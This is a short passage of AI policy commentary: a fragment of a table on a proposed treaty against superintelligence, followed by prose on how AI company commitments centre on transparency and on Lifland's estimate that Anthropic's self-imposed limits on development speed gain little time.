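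| Treaty against superintelligence | The treaty takes effect | A council led by the United States and China | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | People can develop superintelligence safely |

Companies' commitments to each other and to the government are almost entirely about transparency. They determine who may examine a model and who receives the report, but each company decides how to respond to the findings. Anthropic has set itself the two clearest limits on speed, the 14-day waiting period and the later start of its next pretraining run. By Lifland's estimates, neither gains much time, and Anthropic can drop either whenever it likes.
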